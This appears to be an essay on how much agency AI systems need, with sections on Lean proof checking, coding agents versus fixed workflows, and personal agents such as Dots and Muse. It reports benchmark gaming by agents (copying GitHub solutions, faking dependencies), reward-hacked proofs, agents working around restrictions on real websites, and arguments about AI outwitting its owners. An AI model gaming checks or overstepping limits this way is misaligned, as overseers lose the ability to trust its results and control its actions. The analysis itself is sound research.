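Training could also cause trouble. The olympiad team used reinforcement learning and general-purpose methods instead of specialised mathematical tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. If OpenAI trained the 2026 model similarly, it rewarded the model for success. Such training favours whatever earns the reward, which is usually a correct proof but could also be a convincing wrong one or a trick that fools the grader.

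### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians can guard against wrong proofs with a proof checker, such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes how each step in a Lean proof replaces the current goal with easier ones until none remain.

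Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, and the model must supply a whole number *k* for which 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*. It proposes *k* = *m* + *n*. The goal becomes 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which follows from a basic rule of algebra, so Lean accepts the proof. If the model had proposed *k* = *m* + *n* + 1, the new goal would be false and no permitted step could finish the proof, no matter how confidently the model explained its choice.

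Finding the right *k* was easy here, but choosing such an expression is generally the hard part of writing a proof. It takes ingenuity that checking a step does not, because the writer can introduce any expression and so has infinitely many possible next steps. A Go player, by comparison, chooses from at most 361 points on the board.

This asymmetry makes mathematics very well suited to AI. A mathematician can accept a checked theorem without trusting the system that proved it, even if that system is unreliable or trying to deceive people. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as moving trust from the model to Lean's kernel, the part of the program that applies the rules. The same kernel checks everyone's proofs, so people have one program to examine instead of a new model every few months.

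Proofs are often checked by software only after the argument has been found and written up. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments for ten results published in August 2026, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. In the October release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof by October 10. The others needed expert readers, who are scarce. When OpenAI tried ten research problems in February, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A complete Lean proof could not contain a sign error like the one behind the three withdrawals, because Lean would reject the step containing it.

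### What a checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone left out "positive" in the formal version, a model could disprove that version in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would rightly accept the disproof, but the real theorem would still be true.

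On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Confirming this takes much less work than checking the proofs. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so an expert can read those nine lines instead of 199 pages. Statements about more obscure objects may need long definitions of their own, and each definition could contain a mistake.

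A model could also change the theorem statement to one that is easier to prove. NVIDIA's *Math (formal language)* describes a grader that prevents this by replacing any theorem statement in the model's output with the official one. People still have to write the official statement correctly.

A proof checker such as Lean does not examine how a system found its proof. If a model broke into a university's server and copied an unpublished proof, Lean would accept the copy. Proof checking can therefore replace trust in the system's answer, but not trust in how the system behaves while it works. To guard against bad behavior, developers need to restrict what the system can access or monitor what it does.

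A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct solution that passes its tests, and doesn't measure whether the code is readable or reusable. This matters because much of a proof's value comes from its ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas in the papers. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. The October results are thus strong evidence that AI systems can be useful to mathematics, but so far only weak evidence that this work is useful to anyone else.

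### Code, science and business

Code with a full specification is the case closest to mathematics, because a checker like Lean can verify a proof that a program meets its specification. Writing a full specification is difficult. If a company wants a program to sort its customers' names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order, a program that returns an empty list would meet the specification. The company can add that the output must contain exactly the same names as the input, but the program might still take a year to run or send the list to a stranger unless the specification rules that out too.

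A careful programmer can write down everything that matters in a sorting program, but nobody can do this for an online shop that customers find easy to use. Most developers therefore rely on tests, which check a program on chosen examples and can miss faults elsewhere.

Scientific claims are harder to verify than proofs. If a model concludes that a drug lowers blood pressure, a program can check the statistics, but not whether nurses measured the patients correctly or whether other patients would respond the same way. Testing the claim requires an experiment, which can be slow, unreliable or dangerous. Experiments can best substitute for trust in the model when they are quick and decisive. For instance, researchers can quickly test whether a newly designed protein binds to its target, but may need decades to learn whether a drug causes cancer.

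Business plans are the worst case of the four. A spreadsheet can check that the costs add up, but whether the plan works depends on customers and competitors. The owner finds out by spending the money, and by then it is too late to reject the plan. The system may also have learned to write plans that convince readers, whether or not the plans would work.

The harm from failure differs just as much. OpenAI's model was useful even though it produced nothing publishable on about 90% of its problems, because a failed proof wastes only some computing time and the reader's attention. A consultant whose plans failed 90% of the time would ruin most clients before finding a plan that worked.

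### Does advanced research require an agent?

Users of AI safety forums have long disagreed about whether a system that can do advanced research must also be good at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence and agency are very strongly linked. Others expect that AI could do groundbreaking science while remaining comparatively bad at gaining power.

Those who see a strong link point out that a chess program sticks to chess because its programmers limited its search to moves on the board. A person who had to produce the best possible chess would get a copy of Stockfish, a leading chess program, rather than spend years studying, and for a harder task they might start by raising money. A general AI might likewise find it easier to gather resources than to attack a hard problem directly. On this view, any system that can complete a hard enough task can also think of plans that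 involve betraying the people who gave it the task. For example, building a company that beats established competitors with a real product requires outwitting people, and a system that can outwit competitors is close to being able to outwit its owners.

Their opponents reply that this argument starts with a system that is already highly agentic. Such a system might misbehave on almost any task, so its behaviour doesn't reveal how much agency a task requires. They ask instead how agentic the first system able to do the task will be. Evolution shaped humans strongly for agency, and humans came to dominate the planet long before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI developers could produce these abilities in a different order. The opponents accept that this reassurance has a limit, because a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous even in its weakest areas.

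OpenAI's model solved more than 200 open problems in mathematics without first gaining control of anything, and most of its results needed little more than a prompt and a few hours of computing. This is good evidence against the idea that all advanced research requires acting on the world.

The October release is much weaker evidence about other fields. Money and allies seldom help anyone find a proof, so in mathematics it is usually best to work on the proof directly. A cancer researcher needs funding, patients and permission, and might do better by becoming good at obtaining them. The release also doesn't show that the model couldn't pursue goals in the world. OpenAI describes it as a frontier model, not a specialised theorem prover, and it might pursue such goals well in a different scaffold.

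### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased model | High | Low | High | High | Results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, with few practical uses so far |

OpenAI's model rates high on underspecification because a typical prompt stated the problem but not how to solve it. It would rate medium if a mathematician guided its choice of approach. Its directness is rated low on the assumption that it could only reason, read and write proofs. With open internet access, it could affect the world before it returned an answer, so a rating based on the answer alone would be too low.

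## Programming tools, from code completion to coding agents

Programmers can choose between AI tools with very different amounts of agency for the same job. A completion tool suggests the rest of the line a programmer is typing, and a chatbot answers questions about code. A fixed workflow takes a bug report through steps that people wrote in advance. A coding agent chooses what to read, change and test, and keeps going until the tests pass or it gives up. Researchers can put the same model into several of these designs, so programming offers some of the best evidence on what agency adds.

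### One bug, four tools

Suppose a customer of an online bookshop uses a £20 voucher to buy a £15 book, and the website shows a total of −£5.

With a *completion tool*, the programmer does most of the work. They find the file that calculates prices, see that it subtracts the voucher without checking the result, and start typing a fix. The tool predicts the rest of the line, which sets any negative total to zero. The programmer accepts the suggestion with one key and runs the tests.

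With a *chatbot*, the programmer pastes in the complaint and the pricing code. The chatbot explains the mistake, writes a corrected version and perhaps asks whether the customer should keep the unused £5. It has access only to what the programmer pasted, and the programmer still has to copy the correction back and test it.

A *fixed workflow* needs only the complaint and the shop's code. An ordinary program prompts the model for the files that look relevant, then for the lines to change, then for several possible corrections. It also prompts the model for a test that checks that the total is zero when a customer buys a £15 book with a £20 voucher. The program runs this test on every correction and gives the programmer one that passes.

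A *coding agent* might search the code for "voucher", reproduce the fault, correct the pricing file and run the tests. Suppose a test then shows that the emailed invoice is still −£5, because the invoice code does the subtraction separately. The agent can open the invoice file, correct it and rerun the tests. The workflow would fix the invoice only if its first step had selected that file, or if its author had included a step for searching again.

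### The workflow that beat early agents

SWE-bench, the best-known test of such tools, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. A system solves a problem if its changes pass the tests that came with the original fix. Early results on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 self-contained problems, suggested that agency was essential. GPT-4 solved 2.67% when a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote its changes in a single step. It solved 18% in SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search, edit and run commands.

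Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether a system had to be an agent to do this well. Their fixed workflow has three stages:

1. *Locating.* The program shows the model the names of all the project's files and asks which look suspicious. It adds files whose text resembles the bug report, then narrows the search to particular functions and lines.
2. *Repairing.* The model picks four sets of places to edit and writes ten possible corrections for each, making 40.
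3. *Validating.* The model writes tests meant to reproduce the fault. The program keeps the corrections that break the fewest existing tests, then those that pass the new test, and submits the most common one left.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.33% at $2.53 per problem. The cost per solved problem was about $2.19 for the workflow and $13.80 for the agent.

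Agentless beat every open-source agent in the comparison, but some commercial agents did better, the best scoring 43%. Most of the commercial agents' makers didn't disclose which model they used, so a better model may explain some of the difference, but one agent that used GPT-4o scored 38%.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the models of the time were bad at using freedom. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns over a problem, and one early mistake could mislead it for the rest. The workflow also produced unreliable tests. Of the 213 that appeared to reproduce the fault, only 94 showed it as fixed once the official correction was applied.

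### Later comparisons

Developers kept using fixed workflows. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version of Agentless to evaluate its models. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (November 2026) still treats workflows and agents as complementary.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for an Agentless-style workflow and then adapted it to work as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, the workflow solved 60.4% and the agent 48.6%. But the workflow wrote 40 corrections and 40 tests for each problem, while the agent had one try. With one correction and one test, the workflow solved 48.0%, so its lead seems to come from making many attempts and choosing well among them. An agent could do that too, at a higher cost.

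Combining a fixed workflow with agents can work better than either alone. *VulnResolver* (2026) compared systems using the same underlying model on security faults. An Agentless-style workflow fixed 48.8% of them and SWE-agent fixed 37.5%. Adding two agents to the workflow, one to gather relevant code and one to work out what safe behaviour required, raised its score to 75.0%. The combined system cost less per problem than SWE-agent. People had set the order of the main stages, so the agents could choose their own steps only where searching helped.

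The clearest result in favour of agents comes from a different kind of repair. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) introduced errors into five published analyses that ran correctly, making 130 broken versions. A repair counted as successful only if the program ran and reproduced the original results.

In the fixed loop, a program ran the broken script, sent it to the model, Qwen3-Coder, with the error messages, and ran whatever the model returned, up to five times. The fullest version of the loop also gave the model the published paper and all the supporting scripts. The same model was then used in two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, which could inspect files and run commands for up to 20 minutes.

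| Errors introduced | Fixed loop | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a wrong file path or missing package | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| In the code, such as missing variables | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural, such as missing functions | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents gained most on the simplest errors, such as wrong file paths. A likely reason is that they could list the files in a folder, while the model in the loop had to guess where a file was. Error messages can't explain the difference, because the loop also showed them to the model. The time limits also differed, so the agents may have had more attempts.

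Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fixed loop repaired up to 78.7% of the middle group and 73.5% of the structural errors, slightly more than OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder. A team that wanted to avoid agents could therefore have recovered much of the lost performance by switching to a better model, but not all of it, because Claude Code did better than both.

Agency can lower performance on very short tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model on writing single methods, which are small named pieces of a program. The model scored 66.57 when it wrote the answer directly and 39.62 in an agent scaffold limited to ten steps. With 75 steps it scored 63.51, still slightly below its score without a scaffold.

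### Current agents

Scores have risen a lot since Agentless. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) ran 18 models in one coding agent, which solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model. Even the lowest score is above the Kimi-Dev workflow's 60.4%. But most of these models are probably stronger than Kimi-Dev, so the gap doesn't measure the value of agency.

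*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a harder benchmark, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of them. The paper also tested three other models in three scaffolds each. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

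All three scaffolds were agents, so the comparison doesn't show that agency no longer matters. Even the simplest was an agent whose only tool could run any command. A benchmark also can't show much difference between systems when most of them solve nearly everything. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) found a larger difference where scores were lower. With GPT-5.4, its team of agents resolved 67.4% of issues, 6.3% ahead of Claude Code.

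Dan and colleagues also found agents getting around the test. Before they cut off internet access, one leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, only 237 of those results held up. Some agents that couldn't download software they needed made a fake version, which passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in a clean copy. Agentless could hardly have done any of this, since its model never chose which commands to run. That freedom helps an agent find a forgotten invoice file, but it also lets the agent look up solutions it is supposed to work out itself.

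### Adding structure to agents

Building a whole program from a written description takes much longer than fixing one bug. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, collected 50 recent software projects, averaging about 2,000 lines of code, and gave AI systems only a list of requirements for each. They compared three designs with the same tools and the same two Gemini models:

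- A single agent did everything and met 45.7% of the requirements on average.
- A developer agent wrote the program and then passed it to a tester agent. Together they met 49.5%.
- A designer agent wrote a plan first, followed by the developer and the tester. They met only 27.7%.

The single agent began writing tests at about step 12, compared with step 28 for the pair. Zeng and colleagues think the single agent focused too much on fixing small faults and overlooked other requirements. In the three-agent design, the developer tended to follow the plan even where it departed from the requirements, so the designer's mistakes ended up in the finished program.

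The pair's advantage was small and depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pair met 53.5% of requirements and the single agent met 43.0%. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent did better, meeting 48.5% to the pair's 45.5%. Both agents in the pair also chose their own steps, so the result supports dividing up an agent's work but doesn't show that a fixed workflow could build the whole program.

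Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, proposed a fairer way to make such comparisons. They give every design the same model, tools, scoring and limits on steps per agent, and record how many tokens it uses. They ran a single agent and six multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks, three times each. The single agent averaged 76.65%. Only one multi-agent design did better overall, with 79.70%, and it used 27% more tokens.

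The results varied greatly between tasks. On one test of writing short Python functions, a design in which agents debate their answers scored about 95%, compared with 85% for the single agent. All six designs beat the single agent on another programming test, but none beat it on a set of competition mathematics problems. One design used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still did worse overall. In a sample of its work on school mathematics, discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and only six wrong answers into correct ones.

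### When users give agents more freedom

Benchmarks usually leave the agent alone until it finishes, but in practice people often step in. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only about one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

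Anthropic's staff also seemed to get better results with less supervision. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

This doesn't show that autonomy caused the success. If programmers intervene only when they notice a mistake, a new model that makes fewer mistakes will need fewer interventions and succeed more often, even if nobody has decided to give the agent more freedom. Anthropic was also improving the product, and its staff were learning which tasks to delegate and how to describe them. The tasks in the "most difficult" category may have changed too, since Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether they had succeeded. A randomised trial could separate these explanations by having similar programmers use the same model on similar tasks, requiring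 frequent approvals from some and few from others.

People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, so counting only approvals would make them look less careful than they were.

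Knowledge of the task also matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from a novice typically led to five actions by the agent, while one from an expert led to twelve.

Sessions by novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. But Claude also rated users' expertise from the sessions, and a user whose session is going well may look more expert. Still, the pattern offers another reason why long runs and success could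 occur together, since people who understand a task may give instructions that an agent can follow for longer.

### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, and the early ones tested tools with little agency. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, then mainly a completion tool, finished 55.8% faster. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 programmers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with access to Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6% to 46%.

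METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, got a very different result with more capable tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, an editor that offers completion, chat and an agent. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

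These programmers already knew their code thoroughly, which left less for an AI tool to add, and the trial used models that are now old. Its most lasting lesson may be that people's own estimates of time saved are unreliable, since the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication. By February 2026, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This probably removed some of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true gain may be larger.

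All these trials compared AI with no AI. None randomly assigned programmers to either an agent or a chatbot using the same model, which is needed to measure how much time agency itself saves.

### How the gain depends on task length

METR also measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

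The exact figures are less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version, used measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and METR's estimates for the rest. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. And because METR tested agents, the horizon measures how much work can now be delegated to them, not how well a programmer working with a chatbot would do on the same tasks.

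Agency should matter more as tasks get longer, because there are more chances to make a mistake that needs correcting. If, to use invented numbers, each step has a 2% chance of going wrong and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a workflow that never goes back would complete a five-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time. An agent that made mistakes at the same rate but noticed and corrected four out of five would succeed 98% and 82% of the time. Its advantage would grow from 8 percentage points to about 45. At 500 steps, though, even the agent would succeed only 13% of the time, so an agent that is free to correct its mistakes still needs a capable model.

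This calculation favours the agent by assuming that choosing its own steps causes no extra mistakes. That was probably false for 2024 models, which would explain how Agentless won. A workflow can also include checks for mistakes that its designer expects. The agent's advantage is in handling problems that nobody anticipated, which are usually more numerous in long tasks.

Approving every action also becomes impractical on long tasks, as it would have been in the DNA search. At the expert rate of twelve actions per instruction in Anthropic's data, a 500-action project would need about 42 instructions, compared with 500 approvals.

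Agency adds little, and may do harm, when a tool is completing a line or writing a short function. A fixed workflow has often matched or beaten an agent with the same model at repairing a single bug, although agents did much better when the repair depended on exploring the files. An agent is hard to replace on a project that would take a person days, because nobody can write out the steps in advance.

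Programmers usually remain involved even when AI writes most of the code. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
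|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tool | Low | Low | Low | Low | About 26% more tasks completed in trials at three companies |
| Chatbot for programming | Medium | Low | Low | Low | People who use chatbots for technical help value them more, in one survey |
| Fixed workflow | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, with 40 corrections and 40 tests per problem |
| Coding agent | High | Medium | High | High | Up to 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, and tasks of up to 27 hours completed half the time |

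The two benchmark scores come from different models and different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between a workflow and an agent.

The workflow rates medium on underspecification because it receives only a bug report and has to find the fix, but people chose its steps. It rates medium on goal-directedness because it selects fixes by whether they pass tests. The agent's medium rating for directness assumes that it can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and that a person reviews its changes before customers receive them. An agent that could release its changes to the public without review would rate high.

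## Assistants that act for companies and individuals

Programmers can quickly test whether an agent's code works. Few other kinds of work can be checked as quickly, and in 2025 most companies that used AI for this other work gave it little freedom. Consumers can now get personal agents with much more freedom, which look for useful things to do before their users ask.

### What companies deployed in 2025

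Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied AI agents that had real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They narrowed the survey to 86 systems that were in full use or in a pilot. These systems worked in 26 fields, most commonly finance, technology and corporate services. About half served a company's own employees.

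The study calls all of these systems agents, but 16 of the 20 discussed in the interviews followed a structure people had set in advance, which makes them closer to fixed workflows. Only one team let its agents explore freely. Those agents worked in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and software checked their final output.

Survey respondents were asked how many steps a system takes before it needs a person, where a step is a single action such as calling the model or using a tool. Of the 60 deployed systems for which they gave an answer, 46.7% took one to four steps and another 21.7% took five to ten. Only 6.7% had no set limit. A typical system might therefore look up a customer's record, read it and draft a reply before an employee took over.

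Many teams also restricted what their systems could change. Six of the 20 gave their systems read-only access. One company's agent, for example, diagnoses faults in online services and proposes repairs, but an engineer decides whether to carry them out.

### An insurance workflow

One of the 20 systems helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. Pan and colleagues simplified their description to keep the company anonymous, but the system has three stages in a fixed order. Suppose a doctor wants a scan of a patient's knee (the details here are invented):

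1. *Coverage lookup.* The system finds the patient's policy, which covers knee scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy.
2. *Medical necessity review.* It compares the patient's notes with that rule. The notes record seven weeks of physiotherapy, so the request seems to qualify.
3. *Risk identification.* It looks for anything that could cause trouble. One note mentions the left knee and another the right, so it refers the case to a person.

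The model has some discretion within each stage, including over whether a case needs human attention, but people have fixed each stage's aim and the output it must produce. If the patient had seen a physiotherapist at another clinic, a freer agent might email that clinic for the records, but in this workflow a nurse would do that.

Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the process always stops for a person, from an escalation, where the system decides when to stop. The referral in the third stage is an escalation, so it works only if the model notices the problem. If the model overlooked the two different knees, a nurse would need to catch the mistake at a later checkpoint.

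Builders told Pan and colleagues that even an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague. This may overstate the labour saved, because the job can spend much of that time waiting in the colleague's queue. A workflow in which a person checks the system's work could still capture most of the benefit. If a nurse needs 50 minutes to prepare a request but only ten to check one that the system has prepared, the workflow saves 40 minutes. An agent that needed no checking could save only ten more.

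### Why builders limited agency

Builders might have limited agency because it was of little use for these tasks, or because they didn't yet trust models to use it well. As models improve, the limits should remain if the reason was usefulness and loosen if it was trust.

Judging by their explanations, the builders limited their agents mainly because they did not fully trust them. They said they limited steps to keep systems reliable and to control time and cost, and that agents were unpredictable when making their own plans. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top-ranked challenge for 37.9% of them. Prototypes and research systems also tended to run for more steps than deployed ones, and several teams were experimenting with agents that choose their next step. This suggests that they saw some value in the extra freedom.

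For some tasks, though, letting the model choose its steps probably adds little. If an insurer applies the same rules to every request, people can write down the right order of steps once. We can't tell from the survey how often this is true. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, but that comparison measures the value of using a language model at all, not the value of letting it choose its steps.

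A third reason, which would remain even if models improved, is that their work can be hard to check. An insurance system's mistakes may come to light only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment, so its builders can't quickly find out whether a new model can safely be given more freedom. One team in the study could allow more autonomy because it had built separate agents to verify its other agents' work. As in mathematics and programming, it is easier to give a system freedom when checking its work takes little effort.

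The percentages are only a rough guide to companies in general, because Pan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and events about agents. They are also old for this field. The teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and METR's time horizon has since grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. If unreliability was the main obstacle, companies have probably relaxed their limits since then.

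Evidence from later in 2026 is indirect. Google DeepMind's report that people still steer or contribute to 88% of its code changes suggests that strong models don't quickly remove people from the work. The new personal agents suggest that approval may come to depend on what an agent is about to do rather than on how many steps it has taken.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They keep working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot assigned to keep watching an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. A dot can sign in to websites with stored passwords, but Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports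 that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

Meta launched a rival, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". It can book, buy and negotiate for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026).

This kind of initiative uses a lot of computing power. A chatbot runs only when someone sends it a message, while an agent that watches a bill has to keep checking even if the price never changes. OpenAI first offered Dots only on a $100-a-month plan. It told Forlini that more efficient models had made the $20 plan possible, and that its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

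OpenAI's *LifeVal* is a benchmark for such tasks, including finding childcare and completing government paperwork. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), reports that LifeVal has 169 tasks and that scores rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The score is an average reward, so 80.6% doesn't mean the agent finished four tasks in five. OpenAI hasn't published the full task list or the scoring method, so outsiders can't check the result or test Muse in the same way.

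Completing a task also isn't the same as being easy to work with. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two earlier agents, OpenAI's Operator and a rival called Manus. The researchers chose simple tasks, and participants generally completed them and were impressed. But they struggled in five ways:

- The agents' abilities didn't match what people expected.
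- The agents assumed that people trusted them without first earning that trust.
- They didn't adapt to the different ways people like to work.
- They produced too much communication for people to follow.
- They were poor at judging their own abilities.

Newer agents may not have some of these problems. The study still shows why a success rate can overstate an agent's usefulness, because someone who has to read a long commentary while the agent books a table might have booked it faster alone.

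### What adoption shows

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. The sign-up and usage figures come from different dates, so they don't show what share of people kept using Muse.

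Even weekly prompts are an awkward measure for an agent that is meant to act without them. A user may benefit without typing anything that week if the agent spots an overcharge and gets the money back. Someone who writes six prompts to correct a wrong booking also counts as an active user.

These numbers are good evidence that millions of people want to try an assistant that acts for them, but weak evidence that they benefit from it, because people also sign up out of curiosity. The wider release of Dots is even weaker evidence, since OpenAI attributes it to lower costs and turns Dots on by default for large companies whether or not their employees want them. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps, but that is a forecast of Meta's revenue, not of how much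 users will benefit.

Researchers could get better evidence by offering people money to give up their agent for a month, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with chatbots.

### How much initiative people want

Branwen argued that people would rather have a job done than get advice about it. Katja Grace, in the talk *Will AI end everything?* (2023), suggested that there is also an upper limit to the agency people want. Someone who hires a wedding planner wants the planner to choose flowers and music without constant instructions, but probably not to try to settle a family feud so that the seating plan works better. Grace concluded that the market probably favours a moderate amount of agency, but added that treating agency as a single spectrum is probably too simple, and that people might feel differently about a planner known to be very good at settling feuds.

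One reply builds on that concession. A wedding planner who meddles in a family feud will usually make it worse, so clients are right to object. But if they knew the planner was also excellent with families and finances, they might hand over those problems too. On this view, people limit an assistant's initiative only because they doubt it will be used well, and companies sell narrow products because it is easier to make one job work well, not because customers want assistants to stay narrow.

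The company deployments mostly support the reply, since builders said they limited their systems to make them more reliable, and some were already trying to loosen the limits. The behaviour of Claude Code's users also supports the reply, since they let the tool act without approval more often as they gained experience. Dots and Muse are also much broader than a wedding planner, and their makers advertise initiative as a benefit.

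But some limits would make sense even for a perfectly competent assistant, because competence doesn't give it the right to make decisions that affect other people. A hospital wouldn't want its insurance workflow to change a patient's treatment to one the insurer approves more easily, because that decision belongs to the doctor and the patient. The couple may likewise want to deal with the feud themselves, or think it is none of the planner's business.

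The word "initiative" can also cover two kinds of freedom in Grace's example. The couple give the planner wide freedom over how to arrange the wedding but little freedom to take on new goals. Better models should lead people to allow more of the first kind, but it is less clear that they will lead people to allow the second. Dots and Muse are an early test because they can suggest goals as well as pursue them. It would support the reply if users mostly accept help they didn't ask for, and it would support Grace if they turn that help off even when it is competent.

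### Why an unwanted action costs more than an unwanted answer

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents happened in tests and internal work, so they don't show how often customers' agents do the same.

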